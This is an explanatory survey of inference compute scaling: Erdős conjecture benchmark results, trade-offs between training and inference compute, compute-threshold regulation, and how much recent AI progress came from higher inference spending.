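A larger token bill doesn't necessarily mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. If b is 1 and token prices stay the same, a longer task raises the agent's cost and the human's by the same factor.

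### Sixty-eight open problems

In mathematics, a proof checker can verify that an answer is correct even if nobody knew it beforehand. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses this to test models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

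Five models got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra had a larger budget than the researchers intended. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the actual prices, which excluded one that cost $405. But the agent could see its remaining budget calculated at the wrong prices and may have paced itself accordingly.

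They also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Over all attempts, including the original run, it solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
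| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The original run would cost roughly $20,000 at the intended budget, or about $10,000 per solution. All attempts together found more solutions, but cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The budget, the number of attempts and the agent's configuration all varied, and some of the money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again, so these figures don't cleanly measure how capability changes with spending.

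The results per problem show why an average success rate can't be used in the formula for repeated attempts. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so it gained nothing there from trying again. On problems 548 and 571, a single attempt would probably have missed the solution. On 56 other conjectures, it completed 172 attempts and solved none.

Some of these failures may be due more to the difficulty of formalising proofs in Lean than to the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model had resolved earlier. The written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model can therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalising it.

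Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 remaining conjectures by 29 October 2026. OpenAI published many of these solutions in a release of more than 700 proofs. The page gives no budgets for solutions from outside Epoch AI, so it's unclear from the page whether they required a better model or just more inference compute.

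### When more compute stops helping

METR draws the curves for agents as flattening sooner than those for humans, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. MIRI also finds a plateau in every release period it analyses. AISI's comparison of runs with and without feedback gives some idea of why this happens.

On HLE, being able to resubmit added 25 points when the harness gave feedback on whether the answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether agents eventually succeeded. A plausible explanation is that agents on those two benchmarks can run code to check whether something works, while on HLE they had no tools. But agents on SWE-Bench Pro also have tools, and their scores still flattened, so being able to run code isn't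 always enough.

Without feedback, most agents stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens. On HLE, 98% of these runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, so a larger budget would not have changed the result. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens, which fits with the curve still rising there.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is missing medical knowledge, the grading or their harness. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the best of ten short runs did much better than one long run. The models could often produce a better answer but didn't settle on it. The grader picked the best answer using a rubric written by doctors, which a patient asking a real question doesn't have. In a small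 pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks, so better selection may help even where there's no formal check.

In the remaining case, the model has practically no chance of finding the answer, and neither a checker nor more attempts will help. This is hard to establish from failures alone. A model with a 30% chance per attempt fails three times in a row about a third of the time, so three failures on an Erdős conjecture are weak evidence that the model can't solve it. Ruling out even a 1% chance per attempt with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures, which at $300 each would cost $90,000 for a single conjecture.

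A better model can raise the chance of success at a much lower cost. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, one of which cost only $47. The other four models each used their full $300 on the same problem and found nothing.

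## Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can get better results by paying for a larger training run once or for more inference on every task. The exchange rate is the factor by which inference compute must grow to keep performance the same after a given cut in training compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 30 times as much inference to reach the same score, the exchange rate for that cut is 30. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much people will use the model.

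### How much extra inference the budget allows

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, calculate how much extra inference a small model can use before it costs as much as a larger one. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on Dp tokens and processes Di tokens over its lifetime. The alternative has M times as many parameters and the same numbers of tokens, so its total compute is M(6NDp + 2NDi). If the small model multiplies its inference tokens by k, its total is 6NDp + 2NkDi. Setting the totals equal and dividing by 2NDi gives

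k = M + 3(Dp/Di)(M − 1)

The first term arises because the small model uses only 1/M as much compute per token as the large one. The second is the training compute saved, spread over the model's lifetime use.

For example, take models with 5 billion and 70 billion parameters (M = 14), both trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training takes 3 × 10²² FLOP for the small model and 4.2 × 10²³ for the large one. Running the large model on 1 trillion tokens takes another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 5.6 × 10²³. With the same total, the small model has 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP left after training, enough to run it on 53 trillion tokens.

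| Lifetime use relative to training tokens (Di/Dp) | Factor by which the small model can multiply its tokens (k) | Its inference compute relative to the large model's (k/M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 | 29 |
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 53 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 |

The last column gives the highest exchange rate at which the small model is still worth choosing. This rate falls with use because the developer saves the same 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP on training however much the model is used. That saving covers 39 extra tokens per original token at 1 trillion tokens of use, but only 3.9 at 10 trillion. A heavily used small model can therefore use hardly more inference compute than the large one before the training saving is used up, and the large model gives better answers with that amount of inference compute.

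The formula assumes that the larger model trains on the same amount of text. If the developer scaled parameters and text together, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, 14 times the training compute would produce a model with only 3.7 times as many parameters. This model would need less compute to run, which would leave the small model with a smaller budget for extra inference. The small model could use 43 times its original tokens if lifetime use equals the number of training tokens, and under 8 times if lifetime use is ten times that number.

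### Easy questions and hard ones

Snell and colleagues compared one of Google's PaLM 2 models with a model about 14 times larger at equal compute. They used 500 competition problems from MATH, a high-school mathematics benchmark. The large model answered each problem once. The small model used its extra compute either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search through partial solutions, with another model grading each step. The researchers sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

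Snell and colleagues compared the two at the three levels of use in the table above (0.16, 0.79 and 22). Extra inference usually beat the larger model on easy and medium problems, and on the easiest it generally did so even at the heaviest use. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little and the larger model was the better use of compute. Heavier use shifted the results further in the larger model's favour.

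The comparison favours the small model in some ways. The large model got no extra inference, so the experiment can't show which would win if both had some. Snell and colleagues also used the answer key to sort the problems by difficulty, and didn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts. On the other hand, the small model was not very good at revising, even though it had the special training it needed to do so. When it revised a correct answer, the result was wrong about 38% of the time, so the system had to pick the best version afterwards. Current reasoning models learn to check and revise during reinforcement learning, so the 2024 results are probably a poor guide to today's exchange rate, although its dependence on problem difficulty is more likely to have lasted.

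### The rule of thumb from 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, had already estimated exchange rates from five techniques, including repeated attempts and tree search:

| Type of task | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very narrow skills | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
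| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

They had seen the exchange in the last row only for programming problems and formal mathematics.

At these rates, cutting training compute often doesn't save compute overall for a model in wide use. At the low end of the first row, a 14-fold cut in training compute requires 14 times as much inference compute. By the formula above, that saves compute overall only if lifetime use stays below about a fifth of the number of training tokens. At the high end, the same cut requires 196 (14²) times as much inference compute, and lifetime use has to stay below about a seventieth of the number of training tokens.

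Villalobos and Atkinson also found that each technique works only over a limited range. In their experiments with programs that play the board game Hex, weak programs could make up for a tenfold cut in training with about 40 times as much search. This range shrank to nothing as programs approached perfect play, which required both a large model and a lot of search. Combining techniques helped, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected the total saving to reach no more than a factor of 100 to 1,000 for most tasks.

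Their data came from board games, image models and early code generators such as AlphaCode. They had no estimate for written chains of reasoning, which are now one of the main uses of inference compute. Even so, much later work relies on their numbers. Ord cites them for the trade-off, and his conversion of a 1,000-fold increase in inference into a 100-fold increase in training falls within their range. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, cites them for the limits on the exchange and gives an example in which 100 times the inference is worth ten times the training. Where these sources agree, it is mostly because they rely on the same estimates.

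The rule of thumb also implies a split between training and inference that minimizes total compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If one order of magnitude of inference compute replaces one of training compute, the lab can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. In general, if α orders of magnitude of inference replace β of training, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α + β). With β = 1 and α between 1 and 2, that share is between a half and two thirds.

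The exchange also explains why heavy use justifies more training. If the exchange is one for one and the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, developers minimise total compute by using ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference on each task.

### Training a model for repeated attempts

Snell and colleagues took their two models as given, but a developer who already plans to make many attempts at each question can choose what kind of model to train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* looks for the best combination of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k, with separate limits on training compute, 6ND, and inference compute, 2Nk. The inference limit is per token, so it treats all attempts as equally long. Halving the parameters lets the developer double both the training tokens and the number of attempts.

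The researchers used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters: 85 from an earlier study and 21 that they trained themselves on far more text per parameter. They fitted the results with Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation, adding a term that shrinks as k grows. Under the fitted equation, the optimal models were much smaller and trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A fit to the 85 earlier models alone predicted the results of the 21 new ones with a relative error of 2.8%. The best of the 21 beat the best conventionally trained model on all eight tasks.

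On LAMBADA, for instance, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best conventional model, which had 455 million. The inference limit allowed the smaller model 27 attempts and the larger one only two. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model had trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The larger one had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

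This changes the advice for developers, who would otherwise train a model in the conventional way and add attempts later. But the evidence comes from tiny models on simple tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the better model scored 0.14% and the other 0.07%, so neither could really do the task. The scores are also pass@k, so they matter only to someone who can reliably check the answers. After fine-tuning on three of the tasks, small models still did better, but the best ratio of text to parameters was somewhat lower. The paper doesn't test reinforcement learning.

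There is probably also a size below which more text stops compensating for fewer parameters. MIRI cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models under a critical size never learned rare, complex tasks, even with unlimited data. Commercial developers have still been moving towards smaller models, and in MIRI's data the typical model's size relative to the conventional optimum halves about every 15 months.

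### Substitutes or complements

A single exchange rate between training and inference compute makes sense only if the two are substitutes, so that increasing one by a fixed factor always makes up for reducing the other by a fixed factor. They may instead be complements, in which case each extra token improves performance more when the model is better trained.

The exchange rate between model size and inference tokens is not constant when a large model gains more from extra tokens than a small one. Suppose the large model scores 5 points more at some starting budget. If both models gain 5 points from every tenfold increase in tokens, the small model can always catch up by using ten times as many tokens as the large one. If the large model gains 10 points per tenfold increase and the small one still gains 5, the small model needs ten times as many tokens to catch up at the starting budget,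 100 times as many once the large model uses ten times that budget, and 1,000 times as many after another tenfold increase.

Some evidence appears to show training compute substituting for inference compute. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested versions of one 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its pre-training. The models received arithmetic word problems along with reasoning that contained deliberate mistakes, followed by the word "Wait," to prompt a correction. Versions with more training needed less inference compute to solve the same number of problems. However, the paper also found that models got better at correcting such mistakes as pre-training went on. Correcting mistakes is one way extra tokens improve an answer, so more training may also have made each token more useful.

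MIRI estimates an exchange rate for more recent models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. MIRI puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token counts differ by a factor of only 14. If the models with less training also had about a third as many parameters, as balanced scaling implies, each token took less compute, and they needed less than five times as much inference compute in total.

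This isn't a controlled comparison. The models come from different developers and dates, so their training methods also differ, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

The best evidence for complementarity in MIRI's data comes from two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from extra inference on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. AISI's results were also mixed, with newer models gaining more per token on only three of six benchmarks.

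Differences in slope can be misleading, though, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose that successive tenfold increases in tokens take any model from 5% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, and that the larger model is always one step ahead. On a hard benchmark, a tenfold increase takes the small model from 5% to 20% and the large one from 20% to 50%, so the large model gains twice as many points. On an easy benchmark, it takes the small model from 50% to 80% and the large one from 80% to 95%, so the small model gains twice as many. In both cases, the small model needs ten times as many tokens to match the large one. The gpt-oss results could have the same explanation, since the larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks. MIRI also calculated each slope from only two settings of reasoning effort.

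A better test would measure how many times as many tokens the small model needs as the large one to reach the same score, and repeat this at several scores. A constant ratio means that the two kinds of compute are substitutes over that range. A ratio that grows with the score suggests that they are complements. If the small model's performance levels off below a given score, more inference compute will not raise it to that score.

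Performance levels off as inference compute grows, which is the stronger evidence that substitution has limits. Snell and colleagues saw this on the hardest mathematics problems, and MIRI also found plateaus. But MIRI studied single benchmark runs and left out repeated attempts with a checker, the method that gave Villalobos and Atkinson their largest substitution. Where a checker exists and the model has some chance of success, more attempts can still replace a good deal of training. Elsewhere, the evidence supports using inference compute to replace perhaps a factor of ten in training compute. Beyond that, a developer probably needs more of both.

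### Rules based on training compute

The limits of this exchange matter for regulation. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's AI safety law combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a revenue test. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training took up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably meant a more capable model.

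In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, written for the research institute GovAI, Ord argues that increased inference compute undermines rules based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. He expects this to happen first on a small number of important tasks that somebody is willing to pay a great deal for.

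For someone who needs only a few tasks done, using more inference compute on a smaller model can take less total compute than training a larger one. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a 10²⁴-FLOP model has about 90 billion parameters. If a task normally takes 50,000 tokens, using 10,000 times as many means generating 500 million tokens, which takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Someone could do roughly 11 million such tasks before using as much compute as a 10²⁷-FLOP training run. A company with many customers would reach that number, but a criminal group looking for a few software vulnerabilities would not.

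It's less clear that extra inference would make up for the lost performance. Ord's example replaces a thousandfold difference in training with 10,000 times the inference. Villalobos and Atkinson, whom he cites for the trade-off, thought a saving that large was possible only where answers are easy to check, and estimated that it would take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the inference. Ord concedes that current techniques often plateau. He also says that regulators needn't abandon the thresholds, because models with a lot of training benefit from inference too and will probably remain the most capable.

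Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, relies on both points in MIRI's reply, a post that doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. He argues that if performance levels off, and better-trained models lead at every token budget, then training compute still limits what a model can do. MIRI has a stake in the question because it has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

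How convincing this reply is depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to find the most capable models, it is fairly convincing, because those models will have used a lot of training compute. If they want to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, it matters little that a larger model would be better. A model below the threshold only has to be good enough to have that capability, and better training methods and more inference reduce the training compute this takes each year.

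Ruiloba Portilla is less confident about a second route around the thresholds, in which developers use inference to produce training data. A model works on problems for a long time, and the developer trains a new model to give the same answers in less time, then repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The final system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Ord notes that no lab has been seen to do this successfully with language models. Such inference counts as training compute, but the EU threshold imposes duties only once the developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without regulators knowing.

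Epoch AI, in a post written with staff from Google DeepMind, raises three objections to the way such rules count compute:

- A FLOP of reinforcement learning can add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition with about a fifth of the compute that had gone into pre-training its base model.
- Some compute that improves a model usually goes uncounted, such as the training of the teacher in distillation, or of the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning. The EU counts the generation of synthetic training data, but the US executive order that the government has since withdrawn did not.
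- Tools, harnesses and inference budgets change what a model can do after training has ended.

A better way of counting could answer much of the second objection. Answering the first would require regulators to weight different kinds of training, and nobody knows the right weights. The third applies to any measure of training compute, however complete.

Epoch AI still sees advantages in using training compute as a measure. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas a benchmark score is available only once the model exists. Auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. A compute threshold could therefore be used to select models for closer examination, and tests could then be used to assess how dangerous they are.

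Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover the model in his example, but it would be harder to decide which models the lower threshold applies to, since most new models now reason at length. He also notes that the EU's AI Office can already classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which California's law doesn't allow. Regulators who test capabilities directly don't need to know the exchange rate, but they must choose a token budget. If they stop at 1 million tokens per task, they could clear a model that would succeed with the 500 million in Ord's example.

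## How much recent progress came from spending more at inference

New models usually score higher than their predecessors and often write more before answering. Suppose an old model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens per question, and its successor scores 70% with 30,000. If the successor scores 50% when limited to 1,000 tokens, then 10 points of the 30-point gain remain at the old token budget and the other 20 depend on the extra tokens. Comparing the models at the same cost per question can give a different split, because token prices change too. If the successor's tokens cost half as much, it can use 2,000 of them for the old price.

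Forecasters care how much progress came from inference spending because gains that require ever higher spending per task must eventually stop. If the cost per task grows tenfold with each generation, a $1 task costs $1,000 after three generations, and at some point a person would do it for less. A gain that remains when spending per task is held at the old level comes mostly from the model's weights, which the developer pays to train once. Anyone who extends a benchmark trend without separating these two kinds of gain is assuming that customers will keep paying more.

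### Ord's decomposition

In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated the split for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length. For comparison he used the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He worked from Epoch AI's benchmark data:

1. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic scale, for several lengths of reasoning.
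2. He fitted a straight line to those points.
3. He read off the line's value at the number of tokens the base model had used, and subtracted the base model's actual score. He calls this gap the RL boost.
4. He attributed the rest of the gain, from there up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to inference.

| Benchmark | RL boost | Inference boost | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
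| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On these figures, most of the gain disappears at the old token budget. On MATH level 5, Sonnet 3.7's longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the base model's, so each answer cost about 30 times as much at the same price per token.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already estimated that early reasoning models improved by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the pre-training compute. They attributed about half of the improvement to RL, by comparing the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking was switched off. But even with thinking off, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the base model. On MATH level 5, Ord's line rises by nearly 6 points with each doubling of tokens. If the reasoning model also wrote twice as much on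 that benchmark, a direct comparison would put RL's contribution at about 12 points, twice Ord's figure.

Ord's conclusion that RL gave a smaller boost than inference doesn't depend much on some of his assumptions. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than he assumed, part of the boost he attributes to RL came from pre-training, and RL's share is even smaller. A straight line can't be right for scores near 0% or 100%, which affects Mock AIME most, but he reports that S-shaped curves also give a smaller boost from RL than from inference. A bigger limitation is that he used only one pair of models from one company, tested on short questions with definite answers.

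The split also depends on the order of the steps. Ord first counts the effect of training at the old token budget, then adds the extra tokens. Suppose he had started instead by giving the base model 30 times the tokens, and it had gained only 2 points on MATH level 5 because it hadn't learned to use long reasoning. Then 32 of the 34 points, or 94%, would depend on the new training. That is compatible with 82% depending on extra tokens, because most of the gain needs both. A customer can therefore use Ord's figures to see how much of the gain would remain at the old token budget, but a developer can't use them to work out how much of it was due to RL.

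### Holding the price fixed

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, asked a similar question about spending in dollars. They combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. They fitted the trend in performance over time twice, with and without cost as a second explanatory variable. If the trend is flatter with cost included, part of the progress coincided with higher spending.

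Gundlach and colleagues measured performance as ln(Y/(1 − Y)), where Y is the score, which gives a scale with no floor or ceiling. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, the trend in this sample drops from 1.30 to 0.68 a year once they include cost. Over a year, a score of 50% would rise to 79% on the steeper trend and 66% on the flatter one. About half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending. They also compare the flatter trend with the trend for record-setting models alone, which rises by 1.00 a year, and on this comparison the share is closer to a third.

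Cost explains much less on the other two benchmarks. Accounting for it reduces the trend by about 15% on Mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The SWE-bench figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 data points.

The Mock AIME result is compatible with Ord's 92% because the two analyses held different things fixed. Ord held tokens fixed at the point when one company introduced long reasoning, whereas Gundlach and colleagues held dollars fixed over 19 months, during which cheap models also learned to reason. In their data, a $0.10 run reached about the same Mock AIME score as a $1.00 run from three months before. A user could buy far more reasoning for the same money. Holding dollars fixed also hides some of the growth in compute, because when a provider cuts its prices, the same dollar buys more tokens, and the resulting gain appears in the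 regression as progress at constant cost.

### Larger tasks also cost people more

GPQA questions stay the same size, but agents have been taking on longer tasks, so a fixed budget per task can be misleading for them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures the AI's cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same task, to separate larger tasks from extra compute on the same task. AISI found that token use grows roughly in proportion to human time, so this share may not have to rise as tasks get longer.

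Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and last year's model does one-hour tasks for $6. Each new generation does tasks four times as long, and its cost relative to the engineer's either stays the same or rises tenfold.

| | Task length | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| Steady share, next model | 4 hours | $480 | $24 | 5% |
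| Steady share, the one after | 16 hours | $1,920 | $96 | 5% |
| Rising share, next model | 4 hours | $480 | $240 | 50% |
| Rising share, the one after | 16 hours | $1,920 | $9,600 | 500% |

If the AI's cost stays a fixed share of the engineer's, it still rises 16-fold over two generations, and a test at the old $6 would probably attribute most of the gain to inference. But the AI costs no more relative to the engineer than before, so the same improvement could happen again. If the share rises, the AI already costs more than the engineer at the second step. If the agent succeeds only half the time, its cost per success reaches the engineer's cost sooner, because at a 50% share each success costs as much as the engineer.

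Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly looked like the steady case, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more inference relative to the human cost. He expects the length of task an agent can do to grow in proportion to spending at first, then more slowly. A better model mainly extends the range over which growth is proportional. Beyond that range, even for work that is easy to check, he imagines that an agent might need eight times the compute to do tasks twice as long. Its cost relative to a human's would then quadruple each time the task length doubled. He drew his curves with invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence for either case.

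In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for evidence in a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots each agent's time horizon (at a 50% success rate) against its cost per task. Ord divided the cost by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which is the agent's cost for each hour of human work it replaces. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour.

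At its cheapest point, which Ord calls the sweet spot, an agent cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (o3). Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve started to flatten, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long.

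Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. This is rather weak evidence for a trend over time, because the chart covers only a few models and he didn't plot their hourly costs against release dates. He was also puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. METR appears, from its page, to have estimated their prices from those of o1. If so, the true costs for o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower.

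When Ord raised METR's chart in the comments on Greenblatt's post, Greenblatt warned that its curves come from stopping long runs early. An agent given a large budget may leave an essential part of the task until near the end, as GPT-5 sometimes does. If METR stops the run before then, the agent fails, though it might have finished a simpler version if it had been given the smaller budget from the start. The curves therefore don't show the lowest cost of doing a task of a given length.

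Ord accepted this point, which weakens two observations he had just made from the curves. The first was that horizons initially grow much faster than spending, perhaps as its fifth power in some cases, which he thought would help Greenblatt's argument. The second was that OpenAI's newer models don't beat its older ones at every budget. Both patterns could partly reflect when agents choose to hand in their work. Ord also noted that a new model's sweet spot can cost more per hour even if the model does better than its predecessor at every budget. That remains possible in principle, but checking it requires better curves. Greenblatt said there might be a cleaner way to draw the distinction.

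### What the same result costs a year later

All the models in Ord's cost analysis were state of the art at release, as Epoch AI pointed out in its reply, so the chart can't show what the same work costs a year later. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At a tenfold annual fall, work that an AI can first do for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

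Its FrontierMath example is less dramatic. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, and that December GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach about the same score. But GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or a factor of about five per year.

The cost falls as developers distil large models into small ones and train models to reason more briefly, and as serving software and chips improve. Epoch AI still agrees with Ord that the first system to do a harder task often needs a lot of inference. It also warns that models below a certain size may be unable to do general agent work, and that distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The cost of useful agent work may therefore fall more slowly.

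Estimates of how fast the price of a given benchmark score has fallen vary widely with what is counted. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token for a given score fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also counted the number of tokens used, which lowered the estimate to 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the rate ranged from 1.7-fold for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was so uncertain that the price may have risen.

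At the same time, they found that the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but setting a new record takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times more.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a faster fall in the price of reaching a given level of performance, 13-fold each year. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), that analysis follows the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's index instead tracks posted prices across the whole market, adjusted for capability. The adjusted price per token fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), and it didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a buyer who always switches to the cheapest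 adequate model can save far more than the market-wide index shows.

A fall in the price per token doesn't help much if newer models use more tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but found no reliable trend. The estimate depends on how many months of data each calculation window includes and which months the series covers. With 13-month windows, the price falls at an annual rate of 38% between March and July 2026, while with 7-month windows it rises at an annual rate of more than 100% between September 2025 and July 2026. Both uncertainty intervals include zero change, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the paper's first version.

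The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. The series is therefore not evidence against the 13-fold fall.

As prices fall, AI work that is too expensive now becomes affordable later. In the rising-share example, using the AI for the 16-hour task costs five times as much as hiring the engineer. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the AI's cost matches the engineer's after 8 to 12 months. If the next generation's tasks cost 50 times as much as the engineer when that generation comes out, the wait is 20 to 29 months. This is the growing lag that Ord expects between what agents can do and what is worth paying for. With a steady share there is no such lag, so knowing how fast prices fall isn't enough to tell whether Ord or Greenblatt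 is right.

### Comparing both models at the same share

For agents, AISI's cybersecurity results come closest to showing how much recent progress came from spending more at inference. Time horizons doubled about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so progress at the smaller budget was still more than three fifths as fast. This suggests that much of these agents' improvement didn't depend on large token budgets.

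The same results also give Ord some support. For the best models, 20 times the tokens lengthened the horizon only about sevenfold, so the allowance for each hour of human work nearly tripled. Most of the larger budget went with larger tasks, but not all of it. (These are limits, and the agents may have used less.)

An evaluator could settle the dispute by running successive models at several budgets on the same tasks, with known human costs. The agents would need to know their budget in advance, to answer Greenblatt's objection to the METR curves. The evaluator could then track the horizon when agents are limited to, say, 5% of the human cost. If that horizon grows about as fast as the headline horizon, Greenblatt is right about the trend, and longer tasks needn't make agents less competitive with people. If it stalls while the headline horizon keeps growing, progress depends on spending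 a rising share of the human cost, as Ord fears.

A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested that a quicker check is to see whether costs double faster than horizons. If costs double every three months and horizons every four, then after a year tasks are eight times as long and cost 16 times as much, so cost relative to task length has doubled. The check would need the smallest budget that reaches each horizon, rather than METR's total spending, because METR tries to find each model's best performance and sometimes spends many times more than necessary.

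Even this wouldn't separate RL from the other changes between two released models. Only a developer could do that, with controlled training runs.

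## Agent organisation as a separate variable

The repeated attempts described so far were independent. Agents can also divide a task, share results and check each other's work as they go.

### How information moves

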